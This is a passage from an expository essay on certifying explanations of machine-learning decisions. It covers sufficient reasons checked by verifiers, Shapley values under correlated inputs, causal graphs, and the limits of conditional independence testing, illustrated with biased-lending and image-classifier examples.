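On the left, the features in S keep their values from x, and the others take theirs from z. The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, but Alice learns nothing from it, so Bob wants one with no unnecessary features. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any feature from it destroys the guarantee. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. A smallest reason is always minimal, but a minimal reason can have many more features than a smallest one.

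*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find a minimal reason, the *deletion algorithm*. The algorithm relies on a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove a claim about f or find a counterexample.

1. Bob fixes every feature at its value in x.
2. He frees one feature and asks the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, he leaves the feature free. If it can, he fixes the feature again.
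4. He repeats this until he has tried each feature once.

This takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 calls for a handwritten digit. Bob never has to reconsider a feature he kept, because freeing more features later can only make it easier for the prediction to change.

The result depends on the order in which Bob tries the features. The earlier applicant had high debts, a low income, a short time in her job and a missed payment, and her bank refuses anyone with the first two problems or the last two. If Bob frees debts and income first, he is left with the short time in her job and the missed payment. If he frees those two first, he is left with the high debts and low income. Both reasons are minimal, but a feature in a minimal reason need not make a difference by itself. Without the missed payment, for example, the bank would still have refused her because of her debts and income.

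### The bank that lends to anyone white or wealthy

Alice is poor and black, and the biased bank refused her a loan. Bob starts with both features fixed and tries freeing each in turn. When he frees wealth, the verifier finds a wealthy black applicant who gets the loan, so wealth must stay fixed. When he frees race instead, the verifier finds a poor white applicant who gets the loan, so race must stay fixed too. The only minimal reason for Alice's refusal is therefore {poor, black}.

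| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and white | Approved | {wealthy} and {white} |
| Wealthy and black | Approved | {wealthy} |
| Poor and white | Approved | {white} |
| Poor and black | Refused | {poor, black} |

If the bank claims that it refused Alice for her finances, the claim fails certification because the poor white applicant shows that {poor} is not a sufficient reason. The claim that the bank refused her for her race alone also fails. The wealth rule and the race rule scored equally well on error and complexity, but this test requires the bank to mention race. An auditor who can submit applications needs only one query to disprove the bank's claim, and doesn't need to see how the model works.

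*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) also defines a *contrastive reason*, a set of features that one could alter, leaving the rest as they are, to change the prediction. Alice has two minimal contrastive reasons, {wealth} and {race}. The bank could avoid mentioning race by truthfully certifying {wealth}, which would again hide the fact that matters for her decision whether to sue. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a sufficient reason or a full list of the contrastive ones.

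A wealthy white applicant has two minimal sufficient reasons, and a proof that each is valid doesn't determine which one the bank should report. Bob gets {wealthy} if he frees race first and {white} if he frees wealth first. A bank that wanted to hide its use of race would free race first for everyone. An auditor would then see {white} only among the reasons for poor white applicants.

Asking for every minimal reason would prevent this here, but the list can be very long. If a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 problems, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons, because any 10 of her problems are enough for a refusal.

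### Why a proof needs the model's internals

Bob can rarely query every combination of the free features, and he never can if one of them can take a continuous range of values. The black box could behave differently at any input he hasn't tried.

A verifier avoids this by running the model's internal calculations on ranges instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* illustrates the method with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 1 and one output for each of two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the outputs are 15 and 46, so the network chooses the second class. To test whether the second and third inputs are a sufficient reason, the verifier lets the first take any value from 0 to 1.

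One hidden unit computes twice the first input plus twice the second plus the third, so its value must be between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the whole network puts the first output between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. The second output is always larger, so the network predicts the second class whatever the first input is.

The ranges ignore how the hidden units depend on one another, so they are often wider than necessary and may overlap even when the prediction can't change. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explain how a verifier deals with this. Many networks are built from *ReLU units*, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier picks a unit, considers the two possibilities separately, and calculates narrower ranges for each. If that doesn't settle the question, it splits the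 cases again. With 20 units there could be about a million cases, and with 100 units about 10^30. Verifiers usually finish long before that, but on large networks they need a time limit, after which they return "unknown".

For a single decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient. Bob follows every branch consistent with the fixed features and checks that they all end in the same answer. He can therefore find a minimal reason quickly. But finding the smallest reason is NP-hard even for one tree, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports from earlier work, and is thought to be harder still for neural networks. An ensemble of trees is also difficult because its prediction depends on how the trees vote together. An ensemble of 100 trees with ten leaves each has up to 10^100 combinations of leaves.

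### Faster proofs for neural networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* presents a method that does much of its computation on a smaller network, made by merging hidden units that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range for each output, and this range always contains the original network's output. Any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original too.

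If the proof fails on the merged network, the verifier produces a possible counterexample, and Bob runs it on the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the merging may have been too crude, so the algorithm separates some of the units and tries again. It starts with a tenth of the units and adds a tenth each time.

The researchers tested the method on three image classifiers, and also checked how many of the rules produced by Anchors were truly sufficient:

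| Images | Time on the full network | Time with merging | Anchors rules that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 25% |
| Photographs of objects | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

Anchors took less than two seconds per image. Its low scores show that a rule that passes a sampling test usually fails this one. They don't mean that Anchors failed to meet its own standard, which only requires rules to hold nearly always.

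The proofs guarantee less than the definition of a sufficient reason suggests, because the researchers limited how far the free pixels could change instead of letting them take any value. For digits, the limit was 0.01, about 1% of the range from black to white. Even so, when each run was stopped after 100 seconds, the average reason still contained 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the older method. Alice would learn that a 7 remains a 7 if about a quarter of its pixels stay exactly as they are and the rest hardly change. This doesn't answer her question about what would happen if the top stroke were shorter. The network was also small by current standards, with about 1,400 hidden units.

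De Palma and colleagues present an algorithm, FaVeX, that handles larger networks. It saves time in three ways:

- It tries to free large groups of features at once, and switches to single features when that stops working.
- It starts each proof from the case splits that it used in the previous one.
- It looks for a counterexample near the input that came closest to changing the prediction last time.

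On networks with 20 and 100 ReLU units, it was up to 13 and 16 times faster than earlier algorithms.

For networks with thousands of units, the main problem is the time limit. The standard method keeps a feature in the reason whenever the verifier runs out of time, so the reason fills up with features that may not matter. De Palma and colleagues propose labelling these features "unknown" and letting them vary in later tests. This makes counterexamples easier to find. On photographs of 1,024 pixels, using FaVeX for both approaches, they obtained these averages:

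| Network and approach | Pixels in the reason | Pixels with a counterexample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 units, standard | 461 | 0 | 2.5 hours |
| 25,000 units, with unknowns | 462 | 210 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 units, standard | 731 | 0 | 7.1 hours |
| 230,000 units, with unknowns | 733 | 467 | 1.8 hours |

The figures come from ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Pixels could change by about 3% of the brightness range for the smaller network and 6% for the larger one.

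The zeros mean that the standard method could not show that any pixel had to be in the reason. The new approach is much better at this, but its counterexamples are weaker because they may also change the unknown pixels. In the paper's small example, the standard method proves that one feature can safely vary, while the new approach includes that feature in the reason. Both approaches still give a valid guarantee for the reason as a whole. But a reason that contains 733 of 1,024 pixels is too large to explain much, and Alice could not use it to predict anything.

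### Models that make proof easier

A bank that can choose its model could pick one that is easier to prove things about. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that score each feature with a separate small neural network and then add up the scores. Because the features don't interact, Bob can work out separately how much each one could affect the total.

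Suppose an applicant is 9.5 points short of approval. If each feature were free to vary, it could raise her total by at most this much:

| Feature | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|
| Income | 9 |
| Debts | 6 |
| Years in job | 3 |
| Missed payments | 2 |
| Years at address | 1 |

Bob frees the features with the smallest effects first. The last three could add 6 points together, which is not enough for approval, but freeing debts as well would raise that to 12, which is enough. So {income, debts} is a sufficient reason, and none is smaller. If he had freed income first, he would have had to keep all the other features, because income could add 9 points and even one more would get her approved. The resulting reason would be minimal, but twice as long.

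Once Bob has sorted the features, he can use binary search instead of testing them one by one. He frees half of them, checks whether the guarantee still holds, and then tries more or fewer. With 50 features, this takes about six verifier calls on the full model instead of 50. Sorting the features also takes calls, but these involve only the small networks, and he can run them in parallel.

The researchers compared this method with the deletion algorithm, which also did better when it freed the least influential features first:

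| Data | New method | Deletion algorithm, least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

The new method was slower on the home-equity data, although the researchers say it substantially reduces computation time. Still, reasons with four to six features are short enough for people to use, a big improvement on reasons with hundreds of pixels.

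Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced test values took only five to seven seconds and gave even shorter reasons, with about three features. But only 31% of these reasons were sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. The test values missed narrow peaks and dips in the individual scores, so the reasons looked simpler than they should have.

### Proving that a particular outcome is ruled out

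A sufficient reason guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but Alice may only want to know why she did not get her contrast outcome. Ruling out that outcome can take fewer features. In the earlier digit example, the model classifies a figure with a short top stroke and a line through the middle as a 4, and both features are needed to guarantee a 4. If Alice expected a 1, the line alone is enough to rule it out, because the model never classifies a figure with that line as a 1.

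Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, build a contrast outcome into verification. They point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign, so an engineer may want to focus limited computing time on the first mistake. Their method, ViTaX, ranks features by how strongly they push the model towards the dangerous answer. It then searches for the longest run of features, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all change by a set amount without making that answer overtake the correct one.

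In their example with 16 features, the method tests the top 16, then the top eight, and both fail. The top four pass, the top six fail and the top five pass, so the method reports five.

This certificate identifies features that may change while all the others stay fixed. It differs from a sufficient reason, which identifies features that must stay fixed while all the others change. It also compares only two answers, so the model might still read the stop sign as "no passing". The certificate therefore measures only how well the model resists one particular mistake, but that may be what matters most to someone deciding whether to put the model on the road.

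### Impossible inputs and long reasons

A common objection to proof is that it covers inputs that could never occur. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue that we may not care what a model does with such inputs, and that absolute guarantees often require reasons with many features. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has had a loan before and has missed a loan payment. For an applicant who meets both conditions, the minimal reason has to include both. The missed payment alone would fail verification because the bank would accept someone who had missed a payment but never had a loan, even though no such applicant could exist.

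One reply is to consider only inputs close to the original, as in most of the image experiments. This excludes many strange inputs, but also most of Alice's what-if questions. If she earns 28,000 and wonders what would happen if she earned 36,000, a proof that lets her income vary by only 1% doesn't help.

Another reply is to give the verifier constraints that exclude impossible cases. If Bob adds the constraint that nobody can miss a payment without having had a loan, the missed payment becomes a sufficient reason by itself. He must exclude only impossible cases, not rare ones. If poor white applicants were rare and he excluded them, {poor} would become a certified reason for refusing Alice.

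For some purposes, unusual inputs are the ones that matter. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger should not assume that applicants will never fill in an unusual combination of fields, since someone who knew about the trigger would enter one deliberately. If the auditor proves that certain features guarantee a refusal whatever the other fields contain, no trigger in those other fields can reverse the refusal.

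### Settling for a high probability

The other common reply is to replace certainty with probability. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck use the *same-decision probability*, the chance that the model would make the same decision about another case that shares the named features, with the remaining features drawn from a model of the data. If that probability is 1, the decision is the same for every such case that can occur.

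They note that this probability is hard to calculate exactly, even for some very simple models. The average score of cases that share the named features is often much easier to calculate, and it provides a lower limit. For an approved applicant,

same-decision probability > (average score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold).

Suppose the approval threshold is 0.50, and applicants who share the named features have an average score of 0.80 and a maximum of 0.90. More than (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 75%, of them must be approved. If 75% or fewer were, the average could not reach 0.80, because refused applicants score below 0.50 and nobody scores above 0.90.

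Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck therefore look for the set of at most k features with the highest average score. They add that the average also has the advantage of reflecting the model's confidence, whereas the same-decision probability treats a score just above the threshold like a score of 0.99.

The same-decision probability measures how close a reason is to being sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a corresponding probability for contrastive reasons, which can measure how necessary the named features were. It is how often the decision changes when those features are redrawn from the data and the others are kept fixed. But using probabilities can make the misleading explanation at the biased bank acceptable again, for example if 48 of every 100 applicants are poor and black, 2 are poor and white, 10 are wealthy and black, and 40 are wealthy and white.

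| Reason for refusing Alice | Proof | Sufficiency score | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Fails | 96% | 17% |
| Black | Fails | 83% | 4% |
| Poor and black | Passes | 100% | 52% |

With a threshold of 95%, {poor} now counts as a sufficient reason, because 48 of the 50 poor applicants are black and are therefore refused. Race has a necessity score of 4%, although Alice would certainly have got the loan if she had been white. The score is low because only 2 of the 50 poor applicants are white, so redrawing her race from the poor applicants rarely changes it. If Bob redrew it from all 100 applicants, the score would be 42%. Which score is right depends on how one treats inputs that tend to occur together.

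### Reasons for one prediction and for the whole model

Probability also makes minimal reasons harder to find. Fixing another feature never weakens a proven guarantee, but it can lower a probability. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and Bob is explaining why the biased bank approved a wealthy black applicant. The bank approves 75% of all applicants but only 50% of black applicants, so if Bob starts with no features fixed and then fixes her race, the probability of approval falls.

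The deletion algorithm can then return a reason that is not minimal. Suppose the threshold is 70% and Bob tries to free wealth first. With only race fixed, the probability is 50%, so he keeps wealth fixed. He then frees race and reports {wealthy}, although the empty list would have met the threshold. A second pass would correct this mistake, but in other cases no single feature can be freed even though several could be freed together.

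*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that this difficulty disappears for *global* reasons, which concern the whole model rather than one prediction. The global score of S is the probability that an applicant chosen at random gets the same decision as another chosen at random from those with the same values for the features in S. At the biased bank, it is 62.5% for the empty list, 75% for either wealth or race, and 100% for both. Adding a feature can lower the probability for one applicant, but never the average over all applicants, so removing features one at a time always leads to a minimal reason.

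This gives a sharp contrast between global reasons and *local* ones, which explain one prediction. The last two rows of the table combine the paper's new results with earlier work on single decision trees:

| Task | Single decision tree | Neural network or tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal local reason, by proof | Polynomial time | One hard proof per feature |
| Minimal local reason, by probability | NP-hard | NP-hard, even on a fixed dataset |
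| Minimal global reason, by probability | Polynomial time if features are independent | Polynomial time on a fixed dataset |

The paper also considers finding the smallest reason rather than a minimal one. For global reasons on a fixed dataset with independent features, an algorithm that adds the most useful feature at each step finds a reason within a known factor of the smallest size. For local reasons, guaranteeing any such factor is NP-hard.

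These results are more useful to an auditor than to Alice, who is asking about one refusal. The global results for neural networks also depend on using a fixed dataset, on which a reason can get a perfect score for a trivial cause. If each applicant has a different file number, no two records share a file number but differ in decision, so {file number} gets a global score of 100% even if the model ignores it. A precise income figure could score almost as high. An auditor would need to leave out such features, or group their values into bands, before treating the score as evidence about how the model decides.

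## Correlated inputs, proxies and coarse features

Queries and proofs both establish what f does with particular inputs, which is enough to answer many questions. Each input feeds directly into the prediction, so if Alice asks what the bank's model would have decided if she had earned 36,000, with everything else unchanged, Bob can change one number and run f.

But Alice's question often doesn't make clear which inputs Bob should change. She may ask how much her income mattered, when people with high incomes also tend to have large debts. She may ask what would have happened if she were white, when race is not an input. Or she may ask what would have happened if she had only one debt, when there are several kinds of debt. Even if Bob knew the output of f for every possible input, each of these questions could have more than one answer.

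### Sharing credit between correlated inputs

The credit that SHAP gives a feature, averaged over all the orders of the features, is its *Shapley value*. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have their actual values.

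To calculate that average, Bob has to choose values for the features outside S. In the *marginal* version, he draws them from the whole population, whatever the values of the features in S. In the *conditional* version, he draws them only from cases that share those values. The two versions agree when the features are independent but differ when they are correlated.

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always a copy of x₁ and both average zero. For the input (1, 1), the averages are as follows:

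| Version | Neither fixed | Only x₁ fixed | Only x₂ fixed | Both fixed | Credit to (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Two features can be ordered in two ways, each with a weight of ½. In the conditional version, fixing x₂ at 1 raises the average to 1 because every case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. The credit for x₂ is therefore ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5, even though f ignores x₂.

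Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and treated marginal ones as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages are the right definition. When Bob types a different income into the program, the debts field stays as it was, even though income and debts may be linked in people's lives. Marginal averages are exactly what he would observe if he changed the inputs this way.

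Rozenfeld (2024) argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the conditional version treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. If we always add causes before their effects, the credit is (1, 0) when x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 1) when x₂ causes x₁. The conditional version averages the two. This matters less when the correlation is weaker. By Rozenfeld's formula for linear models, a correlation of 0.6 would give (0.7, 0.3) in this example.

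This matters in an audit. Suppose a bank's model uses only x₁, which is race. If the bank adds nine fields that always duplicate race and the model ignores them, the conditional version gives race only a tenth of the credit, while the marginal version still gives race all of it.

But a dishonest bank can exploit the marginal version too. If x₂ always equals x₁, the models x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ make the same decision about every real applicant. Their marginal credits at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). The bank could therefore move all the credit from race to its copy by switching from the first model to the second. The conditional version gives (0.5, 0.5) for all three models because it uses only inputs that occur.

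The marginal version depends on inputs that may be impossible, such as (1, 0) here. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence, but treats this as a practical problem caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly. That seems to understate the problem if the bank can choose its model's outputs for impossible inputs.

### The diagnosis and the disease

Watson thinks the two sides are answering different questions. For Jack, the patient diagnosed without symptoms, the model-level question is what led f to the diagnosis, and the system-level question is what in his body is causing the disease. Suppose f no longer returns the diagnosis when Bob lowers the heart rate in Jack's record. This answers a model-level question, but it doesn't show that a drug to slow Jack's heart would cure him. His heart rate may be only a sign of some unmeasured process that causes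 the disease. The drug might also change his blood pressure, which Bob left unchanged.

Mistaking an explanation of a model's prediction for an explanation of the real outcome can be dangerous. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. Adding asthma to a patient's record did lower the predicted risk, but a hospital that gave asthma patients less care for this reason would have endangered them.

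Watson recommends marginal measures to audit models and find their faults, and conditional measures for discovery and planning. The first recommendation seems right, as long as the auditor checks how the model treats impossible inputs. The second is less straightforward. A conditional credit of 0.5 for x₂ shows that x₂ carries information about the prediction, which is useful to a doctor who can measure x₂ but not x₁. It doesn't show whether changing x₂ would help the patient. Watson acknowledges that discovery also requires a causal model of the system.

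### Adding a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a graph in which age affects education, seniority and salary; education affects seniority and salary; and seniority affects salary. They criticise the marginal version of SHAP for ignoring that a degree can help someone reach a senior post. The conditional version accounts for this, but they criticise it for also treating a degree as if it could change someone's age.

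Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose half the employees have degrees, and the graduates are mostly young:

| Age | Share of graduates | Salary with a degree | Share of non-graduates | Salary without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75% | 40,000 | 25% | 30,000 |
| 40 or over | 25% | 60,000 | 75% | 50,000 |

Within each age group, graduates earn 10,000 more than non-graduates. The conditional averages don't show this difference, because graduates and non-graduates both earn 45,000 on average overall. To estimate the effect of giving people degrees, we have to keep their ages fixed. Half of all employees are under 40, so the average salary would be 50,000 if everyone had a degree and 40,000 if nobody did. This calculation assumes that nothing other than age affects both education and salary.

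*Do-Shapley values* apply the Shapley formula to averages of this kind. Here v(S) is the average outcome if someone set the features in S to their actual values, letting any effects follow but leaving the causes of those features alone. The outcome can be the model's prediction or the actual salary. For the earlier example, in which f returns x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, the credit depends on the graph:

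| Why x₁ and x₂ are equal | Credit to (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | (1, 0) |
| Something else causes both | (1, 0) |
| x₂ causes x₁ | (0.5, 0.5) |

The last row differs from Rozenfeld's (0, 1) because do-Shapley values average over all orders, including those that put the effect before its cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes how to split such credit into direct and indirect parts. In the last row, the credit for x₂ is entirely indirect because x₂ affects the prediction only through x₁. All three rows produce identical records, so no amount of data on x₁ and x₂ could show which row is right.

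With d features there are 2^d sets S, and earlier methods needed a separate formula and set of trained models for each. Parafita and colleagues train one causal model of the whole system and use it for every set. This works for identifiable effects because all causal models that have the right graph and reproduce the data give the same values for those effects.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further by grouping sets of features that must have the same effect and calculating each group's value once. For example, if education affects loan repayment only through income, setting both has the same effect as setting income alone. With d features, there are between d and 2^d groups, depending on the graph. The paper also proves that all the effects needed are identifiable if and only if the effects of changing each feature by itself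 are, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of about a million. But these checks assume the graph is correct, and they could all pass even if it is wrong.

### Testing for conditional independence

Experts can sometimes draw the graph from what they already know. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead uses causal discovery, in which a program infers causal relations from data. One standard approach tests for *conditional independence*. A and B are conditionally independent given C if someone who already knows C learns nothing more about B from A. For example, if education and repayment are independent given income, the program can leave out a direct arrow between them.

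Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a severe limit on tests of whether A and B are independent given C, when C is continuous. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever A and B are conditionally independent, whatever else is true of the data, then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. Such a test does no better than raising an alarm at random one time in 20. Tests of ordinary independence avoid this problem because one can shuffle the values of A among the cases to see whether its original link with B was stronger than chance.

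*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with an example in which A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus random noise. A and B are connected only through C, but they appear strongly related and C appears irrelevant. Anyone who doesn't think to check that digit will see the same pattern as if A and B were directly connected, so a test that flags a direct connection when there is one will also flag one here.

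Coarse income bands can mislead an auditor into thinking that a bank uses race. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns more than 35,500 and ignores race. The auditor compares applicants who earn between 30,000 and 40,000. If 60% of the white applicants in this band and 40% of the black applicants earn more than 35,500, the approval rates differ by 20 points, even though race makes no difference among people with the same income. Narrower bands would reduce the problem but leave fewer people in each.

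The theorem assumes that the test's false alarm rate must stay within a set limit for every possible distribution at a given sample size. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, considers a weaker requirement, that for each distribution the false alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or less as the sample grows. Even then, for any such test there are dependences that it will detect barely more than 5% of the time, no matter how much data it has. But Sutherland also constructs a test that, given enough data, detects each dependence more than 5% of the time and is almost certain to detect any dependence stronger than a threshold chosen beforehand.

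One of several ways around the limit is to test each group with the same value of C separately, if C takes only a few values. This suits equalised odds, a fairness criterion He and colleagues mention, which requires predictions to be independent of race given the true outcome. When the outcome is just whether people repaid, there are only two groups. Incomes in whole pounds are also discrete, but too few applicants share the same income for this to help much.

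Another way is to assume that the relationships change smoothly with C. Shah and Peters propose predicting A from C and B from C, then checking whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough. Roughly, if they are equally accurate, their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. The test can miss dependences that don't show up as a correlation. He et al. traced the false alarms of a more flexible test of the same kind mainly to errors in these predictions. In practice, then, the trouble seems to come more from ordinary failures to adjust for C accurately than from hidden digits.

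Conditional independence is also testable if one knows how A is distributed for each value of C. Bob can set this distribution himself because he chooses the model's inputs. To find out whether f uses race when income is held fixed, he can assign race at random and run f. The theorem is a problem for people who have only records, such as an auditor who cannot query the model or a doctor who wants to learn about the disease.

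### Race and postcode

Changing an input doesn't answer Alice's question if she is asking about race and race isn't an input to the model. Suppose the model approves applicants from the north of a city and refuses those from the south. Alice, who is black, lives in the south. Bob can certify that the model would have approved her with a northern postcode, but she wants to know whether she would have got the loan if she were white. The answer depends on how race affects where people live.

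Suppose 70% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants live in the north. This may be because northern landlords turn black tenants away, in which case Alice might well have lived in the north if she were white. Or mostly white families from one part of the country may have settled in the north long ago, while mostly black families from elsewhere settled in the south. In that case, if landlords treat everyone alike, a white applicant with Alice's family history would also live in the south, and the model would refuse her.

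In the second case, family history is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlated even if neither affects the other. Witter and colleagues note that when nobody has observed a confounder, different causal models can fit the same data and disagree about what an intervention would do. The answer to Alice's question is then not identifiable. Bob could train a second model to predict race from postcode or the reverse, but even perfect predictions would fit both accounts equally well. If he had records of family history, he could compare applicants with the same history, as the salary example compares people of the same age.

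Without such records, Bob may still be able to narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose first that there is no confounding. Then 70% of all applicants would live in the north if they were white, and 20% would if they were black. Alice belongs to the other 80%, who would live in the south if they were black. At most 20% of all applicants would live in the north either way, so between 50% and 70% would live in the north if they were white but in the south if they were black. The chance that Alice would have lived in the north if she were white is therefore between 50/80 and 70/80, or 62.5% and 87.5%.

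Statisticians call this *partial identification*. More records of race and postcode would make the 70% and 20% more precise but would not reduce the range to a single figure, because nobody can observe where the same person would live under both conditions. The range may still be enough for Alice to decide whether to sue. With the utilities in the earlier example, suing was worthwhile if the chance that race was the cause exceeded 1 in 6. If a court would accept discrimination through postcodes, even the lowest figure in the range is well above 1 in 6.

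If there may be confounding, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose half of all applicants are white, and 35% of all applicants are white and live in the north. Nobody knows where the black half would live if they were white, so the share of all applicants who would live in the north if they were white could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. Based on the records, the chance that Alice herself would live in the north if she were white could be anything from 0% to 100%.

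### Features that combine several inputs

Questions can also lack a unique answer when they are entirely about the model's own inputs. Suppose f returns 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise. The input is (0, 0), so f returns 0. Alice asks what f would have returned if x₁ + x₂ had been 1. Bob could raise x₁, which gives (1, 0) and an output of 1, or raise x₂, which gives (0, 1) and an output of 0.

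For example, a bank might lend only to people who have a mortgage and no card debt. An applicant with neither asks what would have happened if she had one debt. She would have got the loan if the debt were a mortgage, but not if it were on a card. Both changes alter one input by the same amount, so Bob can't choose between them by picking the smallest change. More queries won't help either, since there are only four possible inputs and he already knows f's output for each.

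Watson and Floridi expect problems with identifiability mainly when Bob brings in variables from outside the model. Here the problem comes from the translation into Alice's terms, even though there are no outside variables or confounders. It can affect any coarse feature, including one that summarises activity inside a network. In the digit example, Bob recorded one result for shortening the top stroke, but he could have erased either end of it. If f had classified one version as a 1 and the other as a 4, his table would have needed both results.

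A question about a coarse feature has one answer if f returns the same prediction for every combination of inputs that gives the feature the value being asked about. If the bank lent to anyone with exactly one debt of either kind, Bob would not need to ask which kind. He can check whether the predictions agree by sampling the combinations, or prove that they do if he has access to the model's internals.

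When the predictions differ, Bob could report an average, but the average depends on which people he includes. Suppose 80% of applicants with exactly one debt have a mortgage, but only 10% of those aged 22 do. If Alice is 22, Bob could tell her that her chance of approval is 80%, based on everyone with one debt, or 10%, based only on those aged 22. This is the same choice as between marginal and conditional averages. Neither figure would help her decide what to do, since she can choose which kind of debt to take on.

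### An argument against certificates

A sceptic could use these examples to argue that nobody can certify the explanations people most want:

1. An explanation has to answer what-if questions.
2. Nobody can certify an answer unless the question has only one.
3. The features that make explanations useful, such as race, pen strokes and total debt, often leave what-if questions with more than one answer.
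4. Therefore, nobody can certify many useful explanations.

The first premise follows from Woodward's account, and giving it up would be a high price for certificates.

A natural reply to the third premise is that Bob can replace Alice's ambiguous question with a precise one by stating in the certificate exactly which inputs he would change. For example, he could write "With a mortgage and no card debt, the bank would have approved you", and one query would be enough to check whether that is true.

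This reply works for coarse features at the model level, but there can be too many precise questions. If a feature counts how many of ten problems an applicant has, there are 252 ways to have exactly five. Alice could not follow a list of 252 results, and a certificate for one of them may not cover the case she had in mind. If the bank chooses which result to certify, it can pick the change that makes its model look best. It would be better for Alice to choose, because she knows which changes are open to her. A certificate about having a mortgage, even if true, doesn't help her if no lender will give her one.

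The reply works less well for race. Bob could interpret "if Alice were white" as "if she had entered a different race on the form". Since the model ignores that entry, he can certify that the decision would have been the same, but this doesn't address her concern if she suspects discrimination by postcode. He could also interpret it as "if she had grown up in a white family in the same city". That question is more precise, but he can't answer it by querying f, and the records may not contain the evidence he needs.

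The second premise is too strong, however, because Bob can certify a range of answers. He could certify that f would have approved between 100 and 150 of the 252 combinations, or that Alice's chance of living in the north if she were white is between 62.5% and 87.5%. If every answer in the range supports the same decision, Alice doesn't need a narrower range. Bob can check the first range by querying f, but the second assumes there is no confounding, which no query to f can establish. He therefore has to state that assumption in the certificate, and Alice has to judge whether to believe it.

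## Explanations in terms of a network's internal parts

The certificates discussed so far concern how f's output depends on its inputs. An explanation can get this exactly right and still be wrong about how f computes the output. Suppose a small network returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function called *XOR*. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These methods agree on all four possible inputs, so no query can show which one the network uses.

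Alice may not care about this if she only wants to know how her income affected the decision. But an auditor may want to know whether the bank's model infers an applicant's race from her postcode as a step towards its decision, and an engineer who wants to remove that step has to find it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to answer such questions by reverse-engineering the algorithm inside a network. In the toxic-comments audit described earlier, however, explanations of internal activity improved decisions by at most 4 points.

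### Swapping the carry in a sum

*Causal abstraction* makes precise what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a small causal model, with a few variables that affect one another in a fixed order. A map τ takes the network's internal state and returns the values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change.

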